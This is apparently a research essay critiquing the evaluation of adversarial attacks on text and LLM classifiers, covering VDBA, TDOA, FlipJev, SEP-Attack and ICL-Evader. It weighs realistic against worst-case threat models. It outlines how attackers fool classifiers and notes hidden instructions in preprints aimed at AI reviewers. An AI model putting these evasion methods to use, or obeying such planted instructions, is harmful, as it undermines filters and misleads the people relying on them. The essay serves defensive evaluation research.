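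The five-text results must come from attacks on the whole test set, because an attack on only five texts could only give multiples of 20%. On Emotion, every published rate is a multiple of 0.05 points, which is one text in 2,000. At least 1,995 of the attacked texts were therefore new to the surrogates, so these rows are more useful than the full-data row to someone who prepares on a few texts and attacks others. It also means that the full-data attacker has two advantages over the five-text attacker: she has more texts, and her surrogates were trained on the texts she alters.

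The additional data looks somewhat more valuable if we also consider how similar the altered texts were to the originals. On SST5, the average similarity was about 0.90 with 5 to 40 auxiliary texts and 0.950 with all 2,210, so the low-data attacks moved the texts about twice as far from the originals. If the researchers had held similarity equal, the gap between five texts and 2,210 would probably have been wider.

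A surrogate could probably learn very little from five texts. Repeatedly splitting five texts until each stands alone takes four splits, so the attacker can train at most four surrogates instead of the usual eight. The published settings are two passes through the data in batches of 32, so a surrogate trained on five texts gets only two small updates, whereas with 2,000 texts the first surrogate gets 126. After two updates, a two-way classifier would still give nearly every text a probability close to 0.5, so hardly any altered text could lower that probability by 0.35, as VDBA requires.

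The researchers must therefore have trained for longer or relaxed the threshold, but they don't say which. If they trained for longer, the network probably memorised its five texts and split the other 1,995 arbitrarily. Either way, the surrogate can't have learned much about film reviews or tweets, yet the attacks changed a quarter to almost half of the labels. The most likely explanation is that five standard attack methods, which can each replace several words, change many labels on these datasets whatever model they target.

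The results for different numbers of attack methods support that reading. With all the SST5 texts, going from one method to seven raised attack success by 25 to 27 points, three times the gain from using 400 times as much data. An attacker with five reviews and five methods did better than one with 2,210 reviews and a single method. On Emotion, the two gains were about equal, at 11 to 15 points from more methods and 15 to 16 from more data. Success also rose by 24 to 33 points between the first and fourth rounds of surrogate training on the same texts, though similarity fell.

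The two table rows with public collections are large-data results, although Wang and colleagues call them the "one-shot" setting and describe 50.36% as remarkable for an attacker with a single victim text. That attacker looks at her one text, sees that it expresses a sentiment, and trains on a large public collection instead. The Reddit collection has 43,410 training comments and the film-review collection has 8,530. Attacks trained on these collections beat the five-text results by only 3 to 6 points.

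The film reviews come from the same Rotten Tomatoes collection as the SST5 sentences, so an attacker who trains on them has probably seen many of the SST5 test sentences. Reddit comments did about as well against SST5 as the film reviews, which again suggests that the content of the texts matters little for SST5.

### What chance does to a result from five texts

A success rate of 27.55% on 2,000 texts has a standard error of √(0.2755 × 0.7245 / 2,000), or 1.0 percentage point. On a different 2,000 tweets, the rate would usually have been within about 2 points of that figure. Most of the changes in success rate from 5 to 10 auxiliary texts and from 10 to 20 are no bigger than 2 points. In three of the four columns, 20 texts did slightly worse than 10.

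That margin covers only the texts under attack. The attacker also drew five auxiliary texts, and another five would have given different groups and different surrogates. If half of the reviews are favourable, the chance that all five fall on the same side is 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6%, and a split of such a set can't separate praise from complaint. Let σ be the amount by which the success rate varies from one draw to another, and p the true average rate. The variance of a published rate from a single draw is then roughly

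σ² + p(1 − p)/n,

where n is the number of attacked texts. With σ at 1 point, the published 27.55% would be accurate to about 3 points either way. With σ at 6 points, the margin would be 12, nearly as large as the whole gain from five texts to 2,000. Testing on more tweets wouldn't help, because n affects only the second term.

The standard deviation of VDBA's success rate across different draws of the same size is unknown. The researchers acknowledge that success "fluctuates significantly" with very few texts, but they report one rate per size and no repeated draws. Repeating the draws would be easy, since everything except the final test runs on the attacker's computer. A researcher could draw five texts twenty times, run the whole attack each time, and report the average success rate and its standard deviation.

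A wide spread across the twenty draws would mean that the choice of texts matters and that a single published rate depends partly on luck. A zero-query attacker couldn't tell whether she had drawn a good set, so she would care more about the poorer draws than the average. If all twenty draws gave 27% or 28%, the attack would be dependable, but one would suspect that the texts contribute nothing, which the shuffled-label control would confirm or rule out.

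TDOA has the same gap. Wang and colleagues always use fifty texts, so we can't tell whether twenty would do as well or five hundred much better. They also don't report drawing a second sample of fifty.

### Replacing the parts of the attack

If the surrogate learns something specific from the auxiliary texts, how the attacker groups them should matter. Both studies tested this by swapping the embedding model and the clustering algorithm.

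The most revealing swap in the VDBA experiments replaced T5 embeddings with one-hot vectors, which record only which vocabulary words are present. Grouped this way, two reviews are alike only if they share words, and "awful" is as far from "dreadful" as it is from "wonderful". The swap lowered attack success by only about 1.5 points, which the researchers take as good news for attackers in languages without pre-trained models. But the argument for VDBA was that moving from a group of unfavourable texts to a group of favourable ones must change the fine label. Groups formed by shared words are much less likely to follow that division, yet the attack worked almost as well with them.

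The success of one-hot vectors is less surprising for TDOA, because its groups also depend on the service's labels. SST5 has only five labels, and a one-hot vector separates them perfectly. Wang and colleagues compared T5, CLIP, XLNet and one-hot vectors, found success rates between 40% and 50% for all four, and concluded that the differences appear random. They say the same of three clustering algorithms, whose success rates ranged from 50.3% to 51.9% on Emotion but from 41.36% to 53.65% on the multi-label classifiers. If that 12-point spread is random, as the researchers say, then random variation is as large as many of the gains they attribute to their method.

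The number of groups had opposite effects in the two attacks. VDBA worked best with two groups and got worse with three or four. TDOA's average success on the GPT models rose from 38.03% with two groups to 43.47% with three and 50.40% with four. If the groups captured a real division in the texts, one would expect both attacks to work best with similar numbers of groups. TDOA's average similarity also fell from 0.976 with two groups to 0.947 with four, which means it altered the texts about twice as much. That alone could explain much of the rise in success.

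However, when Wang and colleagues replaced TDOA's clustered surrogate with an existing model, average success on the GPT models fell by 22.95 points, to roughly 20%, and the share of labels removed from the multi-label classifiers fell by 26.15 points. At face value, the fifty texts account for more than half of the attack's success.

The comparison is confounded, though. For the GPT models, the replacement was Claude, an LLM that answers with a label. TDOA ranks words by how much deleting them changes a probability, and the researchers don't explain where they got that probability. An existing model also has no clusters, so the attack had no farthest label to target unless the researchers defined one separately. The swap may therefore have removed two parts of the method at once. Removing the farthest-label strategy alone lowered average success by 8.5 points, from 45.53% to 37.05%. Average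 similarity also rose by 0.01 after the swap, from about 0.97. This means the altered texts were about a third closer to the originals, and smaller changes fool fewer classifiers.

The multi-label result is suspicious for another reason. The replacements were public classifiers trained on the same Reddit collection as the victims, so they should make good surrogates. It would be odd if a network that had received six updates from fifty texts were better by 26 points. The stopping rule, which ends the attack once the surrogate's prediction changes, may explain the gap. A classifier with 28 emotions changes its prediction easily, so the attack may stop after one or two words. A surrogate with three broad groups changes its prediction less easily, so the attack alters much more of the text before stopping. In that case TDOA's surrogate helps mainly because its prediction is hard to change. Shuffling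 the labels would test this, because it removes the service's answers while keeping the network, the number of groups and the stopping rule the same.

A defence experiment on VDBA suggests something similar. The researchers trained a BERT classifier on extra examples made with the same five attack methods that VDBA uses, and VDBA's success rate fell from 46.20% to 23.85% on Emotion and from 49.81% to 22.27% on SST5. About half of the successes disappeared once the classifier had learned to tolerate those methods' typical edits. This is what one would expect if the edits were unspecific, though it doesn't prove that they were.

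### Attackers with other assets

Other recent attackers have no auxiliary texts, or have very different resources, and their results help to put a value on fifty texts.

*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) is the best-controlled test of a small dataset. The target is Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers a developer's question with a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The attacker looks for one short suffix that will turn a correct "yes" into "no" when added to any document. She starts from a seed phrase, makes small random word changes, and scores each version by the average probability of "no" across ten training documents. She keeps the sixteen best versions, changes those, and repeats, trying up to 5,000 versions. The suffix is not allowed to name the subject of the question, so the right answer stays the same.

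Across nine datasets, with one suffix each, the suffixes flipped 114 of 264 documents (43%) that the search had not used. None flipped when a neutral note was added instead, or when the documents were left unchanged. Altered versions of the suffixes, with words removed or reordered, flipped at most 4% overall. The search repeats promising queries before accepting a flip, because identical requests to Jev give slightly different probabilities. With these controls, one can attribute nearly all of the 43% to the search.

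But little of the information came from the ten documents. Scoring 5,000 versions on them takes up to 50,000 queries, each of which returns probabilities. At Liu and colleagues' estimate of about 10 cents for 2,000 queries on an email, 50,000 queries would cost about $2.50 for texts of that length. The suffixes also worked on questions for which the attacker had no documents. One suffix found using full scientific papers flipped 90 to 100% of the documents in five other datasets, including on questions about sports news and patents, so the search had evidently found a weakness of Jev rather than a fact about the documents. The average flip rate over all 72 pairs of datasets was only 18%.

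Liu and colleagues give a margin of 37 to 49% for the 43%, but that margin treats the 264 documents as independent. There were only nine suffixes, one per dataset, and their rates ranged from 10% to 67%. A prediction for a tenth dataset should have a range closer to 10 to 67%.

*SEP-Attack* assumes an attacker who has four surrogates, which are classifiers already trained for the victim's task, and who can submit ten altered versions of each text. It weights the surrogates in several ways, creates altered texts for each set of weights, and submits the ten that look most likely to transfer to the victim. On three LLMs (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5), it succeeded on 32.3 to 41.6% of news articles and 64.4 to 72.9% of Yelp reviews. Ensemble, an earlier method, reached 9.1 to 16.8% with the same surrogates and the same limit of ten. The search procedure therefore made a difference of 20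 to 56 points with identical data. Part of that may come from the ten submissions, because Ensemble builds on TextFooler, which produces a single altered text.

The study also tested commercial sentiment services from Alibaba and Google with 100 Yelp reviews. Against Alibaba's service, SEP-Attack had a 64.1% success rate, compared with 59.8% for the best rival, a hard-label attack with 100 queries per text. Those percentages are consistent with 59 and 55 successes out of 92 reviews, a difference of only four. Against Google's service, SEP-Attack's lead was 75.3% to 37.1%, which is too large to be explained by sampling error.

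One ablation, which replaced the chosen weights with random ones, comes close to a control. Random weights lowered success against BERT from 58.8% to 57.3% on news. On Yelp the ablation lists a fall from 99.1% to 89.7%, but the main results give 93.0% for Yelp and 99.1% for IMDB reviews, so the 99.1% is probably a copying error and the real loss about 3 points. The trained surrogates and the search therefore account for most of the attack's success, and the weighting scheme adds little. Testing surrogates trained on shuffled labels would separate the surrogates' contribution from the search's.

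An attacker can also have another LLM rewrite the text, without surrogates or auxiliary data, as in Dynamic Deceptor. Sultana and colleagues also tested a simpler version, in which a single LLM gets fixed instructions and learns only whether its last attempt fooled the classifier and was similar enough to the original. It succeeded on 25 to 92% of texts against GPT-4o, at 1.5 cents per text instead of the full version's 7. Some of its successes are doubtful, because the researchers read its altered spam messages for Llama-3-70B and found that many were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them, although the automatic check had rated them as similar.

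These rates are for filters with clearly separated categories, where plain rewording fails. A few rounds of feedback on the text itself therefore seem to help an attacker more than fifty labels on other texts. This hasn't been tested directly, because nobody has run TDOA on a spam filter.

*ICL-Evader* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker with the fewest assets. She has no auxiliary texts, surrogate model or queries, and her targets are LLM classifiers whose prompts contain a few dozen labelled examples. She adds material that exploits the way LLMs read their prompts, rather than disguising the wording. The attacks reached success rates of up to 95.3% on a sentiment classifier built on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Under the same limits, TextFooler and similar attacks reportedly never exceeded a few percent.

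The 95.3% is too optimistic for an attacker without queries, because the researchers found it by querying the classifiers with many settings and reporting the best result. Applying the chosen settings to a model that wasn't used to choose them gives a fairer estimate. On the larger DeepSeek V3.1, the attack that had reached 95.3% on sentiment succeeded 19.6% of the time. The success rate of the same kind of attack fell from 69.2% to 8% on toxic comments and from 78.9% to 60.2% on illegal advertising. The researchers describe the two models' results as generally consistent, but only the illegal advertising results support that. They also found that changes to the prompt blocked most of the attacks while reducing accuracy by less than 5%.

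The next table sets these attackers side by side. The victims, tasks and counting rules differ, so the last column doesn't rank the methods.

| Attack | Texts for preparation | Queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDBA with five texts (Wang and colleagues) | 5, unlabelled | None | 27–45%, trained sentiment and emotion classifiers |
| TDOA-1 (Wang and colleagues) | 50, labelled by the service | 50 in advance, then 1 per text | 32–51%, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 |
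| *SEP-Attack* | Enough to train four classifiers | 10 per text | 32–73%, three LLMs |
| Dynamic Deceptor (Sultana and colleagues) | None | Up to 8 rounds of feedback per text | 47–97%, GPT-4o |
| ICL-Evader, one attack type (He and colleagues) | None | None, apart from the search for settings | 8–60%, DeepSeek V3.1 |
| FlipJev (Liu and colleagues) | 10 | Up to 50,000 in advance, then none | 43%, Jev |

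### How a stronger baseline can overturn a claim

A new attack can also look good because it was compared with weak baselines. Suya and colleagues sorted image attacks by what the attacker has, and used this taxonomy to find unfair comparisons, in which a paper's threat model allowed the attacker something that a baseline hadn't used. In one case, they added surrogate models, which the threat model permitted, to a query-based attack that had lost such a comparison. The improved attack overturned the paper's claim that its own attack was the best.

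They also found a setting in which more information seemed to hurt. They adapted attacks that use all of a classifier's scores to work with only the few highest. The adapted attacks beat every earlier method for that setting but did worse than the best attacks that see only the label. An attacker can always ignore the scores, so the label-only methods must have been better developed. TDOA's lead over better-informed rivals on multi-label classifiers may have the same explanation.

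VDBA could also be compared with a stronger baseline. Its threat model allows any public pre-trained model, and many sentiment classifiers are public. An attacker could download one, run the same five attack methods against it, and choose among the candidates by the same score. She would need no texts other than the one she wants to alter. If this attack matched VDBA's success rate of about 45% on the SST5 reviews against RoBERTa, the clustering and the 2,210 victim texts would have added nothing, whereas a rate of 25% would mean they added about 20 percentage points. The experiment needs no new method and no access to a commercial model.

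## Realistic attackers and worst-case attackers

How much these missing experiments matter depends on what an operator wants to learn. The operator of a spam filter may want to estimate how much spam will get through next month, or to find out whether any attacker, however skilled and well equipped, could get a certain message through. An operator who wants to know both will usually need more than one test.

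The estimate is an average over the people likely to attack. Suppose that 90% of spam comes from people who reword messages by hand and get 3% of them through, while 10% comes from people who train surrogate models and get 20% through. The expected share of spam that gets through is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 20%, or 4.7%. The threat model for such an estimate has to describe real attackers, including how much effort they will make.

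The worst case is the maximum over all attacks that the threat model allows. That threat model gives the attacker everything she could conceivably have, such as the model's weights and full knowledge of any defence, and limits only how she may change a text. In the spam example the worst case is at least 20%, and the two figures don't rule out 100%.

### What a successful weak attack implies

Research on poorly equipped attackers can serve both aims, because a better-equipped attacker can ignore her extra information and copy the weaker attack. Let I be everything an attacker has, and R(I) the highest success rate that any attack using only I could reach on one service, with one set of texts and one rule for counting successes. If a second attacker has everything in I and more, call it I′, then a tested attack with success rate r gives

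r ≤ R(I) ≤ R(I′).

Apart from sampling error, the tested rate is a floor for every better-equipped attacker.

The inequality can also be used to check experiments. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use the term "hardness inversion" for results in which a classifier looks more robust against a strictly stronger attacker, and they treat such results as a sign that the evaluation is incomplete. For example, TDOA-1 outperformed better-informed attacks in the multi-label experiments of Wang and colleagues.

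The inequality only compares attackers on the same service with the same texts. VDBA's attacker can change 45% of labels with no queries, but this doesn't show that every LLM classifier is at least that vulnerable to anyone with more access. Moving from film reviews to a spam filter, for example, changes both the service and the texts. Even with the same film reviews, VDBA's success rate more than halved when the classifier sorted questions instead of sentiment.

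The second attacker must also have everything the first one had. Someone with one comment and fifty queries has more access to the service than VDBA's attacker, but doesn't have 2,210 texts to train on. Neither attacker has everything the other has, so neither one's success rate sets a bound on the other's. VDBA's main result therefore supports the narrow claim that someone who attacks the same SST5 classifier with the same reviews, and can also see its probabilities, could do at least as well.

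### What a failed attack implies

If an attack never succeeds, r is zero and the inequality shows only that the best possible attack succeeds at least 0% of the time. For example, some defences for image classifiers have a side effect called *obfuscated gradients*, which stops the usual gradient-based attacks from finding adversarial examples that still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) presents attacks that work around this problem, and they got past seven of the nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year.

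An attack can also fail because the attacker chose the wrong surrogate. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine transfer attacks on image classifiers, using 181 models. Some of the models were defended, for example by training on adversarial examples. The researchers estimate that earlier studies, which used only undefended surrogates, understated the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73. Attackers did best when the surrogate and the victim were either both defended or both undefended. On one standard set of small images, even the least effective defended surrogate reduced defended victims' accuracy by 4.61 points more on average than undefended surrogates did. Against undefended victims, the undefended surrogates did better by 49.20 points.

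The same may apply to text. Training a BERT classifier on altered texts roughly halved VDBA's success rate, but the researchers do not appear to have trained the surrogates on altered texts too. An attacker who expected the defence could do so, and might regain some of the lost success rate.

However, an operator can learn something about the threat from realistic attackers when an attack they would use fails. If most spammers rely on typos and synonym swaps, PromptAttack's failure on GPT-4o is encouraging evidence about spam in the near future, though it is almost no evidence about the worst case.

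### Bounding every attacker

Only an exhaustive search or a proof can give an upper limit on attack success. For a 20-word review with 50 synonyms per word, there are 20 × 50 = 1,000 ways to replace one word. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same text, an operator could try them all and know whether any single synonym swap changes the label. Changing two words adds 190 × 50² = 475,000 versions. If every word can change, there are 51²⁰ versions, about 10³⁴, which is too many to search exhaustively.

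Researchers have developed certified robustness, a calculation which guarantees that no change below a certain size alters a classifier's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that this guarantee covers less than its name suggests, because a label can stay the same and still be wrong. A classifier that gives every input the same label would be certified on all of them. If a classifier already mistakes a spam message for ordinary mail, a certificate would guarantee only that small changes to the message won't get it caught. Certificates could also help attackers by showing them which changes are too small to work.

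The guarantee also depends on what counts as a "small" change. A certificate for up to two changed words does not protect against a spammer who writes a new message, so even a worst-case analysis must assume something about what attackers want to do.

### The case for realism

Gilmer and colleagues make that assumption their main target. They argue that research on defences had mostly studied "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern, in which the attacker receives a random input from a dataset and may change it only slightly. They sort attackers by what they may submit:

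| What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| An input she was given, with changes nobody could notice | None found |
| An input she was given, with any changes that keep its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match, cropped to avoid detection |
| Anything that looks like a genuine input | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Anything that delivers a certain content | Spam and malware |
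| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

VDBA and TDOA are near the top of the table because they start from benchmark texts and require high similarity. The spammer they are supposed to represent can write a message from scratch, which puts her near the bottom.

Gilmer and colleagues propose checking a threat model against the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits an unmodified input and hopes the classifier gets it wrong. If a filter misses 5% of spam, a spammer can get about five of every hundred new messages through this way. Some defences increase ordinary errors, which makes this attack more successful.

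Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this in the paper itself. He thinks the number of errors matters less for security than how easy they are to find, how reliably they repeat and whether different models share them. He would choose between defences by approximating deployment conditions, including how often an attacker is present. In one comparison of image classifiers, one defence was worth using only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs.

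The same calculation works for a text filter. If a defence adds c points to the error rate on ordinary messages and removes d points from the attacker's success rate, it reduces total errors when the share of messages from attackers exceeds

c / (c + d).

Suppose paraphrasing every message raises the error rate on ordinary messages from 2% to 3% and cuts an attack's success rate from 40% to 25%. Paraphrasing then reduces total errors if more than 1/16 of messages (6.25%) use that attack. An operator who minds losing real mail more than letting spam through would want a higher threshold. The calculation needs an estimate of what attackers do, which a worst-case analysis can't provide.

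Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for that evidence in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*. The team, which included people from Meta and the security company Norton, describes Facebook's spam defence as four layers. The layers check whether software is posting automatically, whether the account is genuine, whether it behaves like a normal user's, and finally whether the content breaks the rules. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer stopped her, and the same post may get different responses at different times. Studies that test only a content classifier leave out the three layers a spammer meets first.

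They also examined a commercial phishing detector that classifies screenshots of websites. In July 2022 it gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages that imitated commonly targeted sites. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these pages until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The phishers had used simple tricks such as blurred logos (23 pages), cropped images (20) and leaving out the company name (16). Some of these tricks are decades old, and the researchers doubt that anyone computed gradients to make these pages.

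But this sample included only pages the detector was unsure about. If an attacker had used a sophisticated method to make the detector confident that a page was harmless, the sample would not have included that page. In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Their argument also counts against some low-resource attacks. They advise caution about threat models in which a very constrained attacker uses an elaborate method, because she may be able to reach the same goal more simply. VDBA's attacker can't query the service, which is realistic for a mail filter. Her method is less realistic, because she trains eight surrogates and runs five attack methods against each when she could ask an LLM to reword the message.

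### The case for strong attackers

People who favour worst-case tests can accept all of this and still object that past behaviour is a poor guide to future attacks. Attackers use blurred logos because they work. If operators fix that weakness, some attackers will look for another, and testing a filter only against last year's tricks doesn't show how well it will cope with new ones. Attacks also require less expertise once somebody publishes the code for them.

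Gradients may matter less to this dispute than the title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper suggests. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that an attacker without gradients could make random changes to a file, keep the best and repeat. On that view, gradients speed up the search for weaknesses that a patient attacker could find anyway. However, random search needs feedback on each attempt, so this argument holds for a rented model but is much weaker for a filter that returns nothing.

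It is also useful to test a defence against a stronger attacker, because a defence that survives an attacker with full knowledge of it will survive the same methods used by someone who knows less. The reverse doesn't hold, as the seven broken defences showed. Fenaux and colleagues nevertheless focus on transfer attacks, which they call the most realistic because companies keep their weights secret and can limit queries. These reasons apply less to text classifiers, since some services run models with public weights and query limits often only slow an attacker down.

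*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the realists' case for programs that detect intrusions in computer networks. It argues that outsiders can't see such a program's gradients or query it, so resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit. It also describes simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as the most practical attacks. An operator who skips the resource-intensive defences should therefore still test the program against these simpler attacks.

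Zhang (2026) points out in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that an attack paper needs only one success, often under favourable conditions, whereas readers expect a defence to hold against every attack. Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers in the bibliographies of 16 surveys, though the ratio is a rough measure because some of the surveys were about attacks. Still, the difference in standards is a good reason not to infer from the large number of published attacks that many of them are likely to be used.

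Advocates of realistic and worst-case evaluation disagree less than it seems, because they mostly answer different questions. They do conflict over how an operator should use limited resources. Focusing on common tricks makes sense if attackers change slowly and a single failure does little harm, as with spam. Where one successful attack could do serious harm, average performance against likely attackers is the wrong measure.

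### What practitioners report and what attackers did

Practitioners' views provide little evidence about realistic attackers. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Eight respondents with experience of neural networks were asked which attack on one seemed most apt. Five chose poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful examples into the training data. Two chose altered inputs and one chose reverse engineering of the model. The sample is too small to show what the industry thinks, and the question fits a prompted LLM badly because the operator has no training set for the task that an attacker could poison.

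*Towards more Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (Grosse, 2024) lists reasons that practitioners in a larger survey gave for calling altered inputs irrelevant. Some said they controlled access to the data, some said the attack didn't apply to their use of AI, and some doubted that an attacker existed. The first reason can hold for an internal system that sorts company documents, but not for a spam filter, whose inputs come from strangers.

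In one documented case, attackers planned to use surrogate models but dropped the idea. In a 2021 competition that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, contestants altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors, which returned a probability for each submission. Four teams succeeded with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, had meant to copy the detectors by querying them. When they saw that the leader had used only a few hundred queries, they relied on their knowledge of web pages instead.

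The query counts also don't measure the amount of work. The winning team finished on day 42, while the third-place entrant finished on day 12 with almost twice as many queries. The winners had waited to see how others did, so 42 days is an overestimate of their effort, but an attacker in a hurry might well prefer the third-place method.

All these cases involve older classifiers. Attackers can also try putting instructions in the text an LLM classifier is supposed to judge, because the LLM may follow them. In 2025, journalists found that researchers had hidden instructions in preprints telling AI reviewers to be favourable. This requires no surrogate, example texts or queries, only a guess that an LLM will read the file. The discovery doesn't show that the instructions changed any verdict, but it is consistent with the phishing cases, in which people guessed at a weakness and used the simplest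 trick that might exploit it.

### What an evaluation should state

Readers can judge whether an attacker is realistic only if the study describes the attacker, and many studies don't. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers. Only a small fraction defined a threat model explicitly, so the reviewers had to infer most of the threat models from the experiments. Some of the papers that did define a threat model ran no experiment that matched it.

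*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) clearly states what its attacker can access. The attacker can train a surrogate model on a public labelled dataset but has no access to the victim's architecture, parameters or query interface. The researchers send the same altered examples to LLMs and conventional classifiers, so a difference in success can't come from a difference in access.

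A study should also specify who the attacker is and what she gains. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend describing her knowledge of and access to every part of the system, not only the model, and counting human time among the resources an attack uses. They also recommend dropping ambiguous terms such as "black-box". The table applies these points to TDOA-1 and to an invented spammer.

| What to state | TDOA-1 against GPT-4o | An invented spammer |
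|---|---|---|
| Who she is and what she wants | Anyone who wants a different label; any change counts | A seller of pills who wants her messages in inboxes |
| What she holds | Fifty victim texts, a pre-trained embedding model and a list of synonyms | Forty of her own messages, ordinary mail from her inbox and a rented LLM |
| All queries, including preparation | Fifty for labels, then one per text; the number of texts is missing | Thirty test messages to her own mailbox, then the mailing itself |
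| Feedback | The label for each of the fifty texts | Whether each test message landed in the inbox or the spam folder |
| What she gains and spends | Not stated | Income per delivered message, minus the cost of accounts and her time |

The factor in the last row can determine whether an attack would happen. Suppose that surrogate models raise the spammer's delivery rate from 20% to 40% on a million messages, and that she earns a hundredth of a cent per delivered message. The extra 200,000 deliveries bring in $20, which would hardly pay for an afternoon of training surrogates. If she earned ten cents per message, the same improvement would be worth $20,000.
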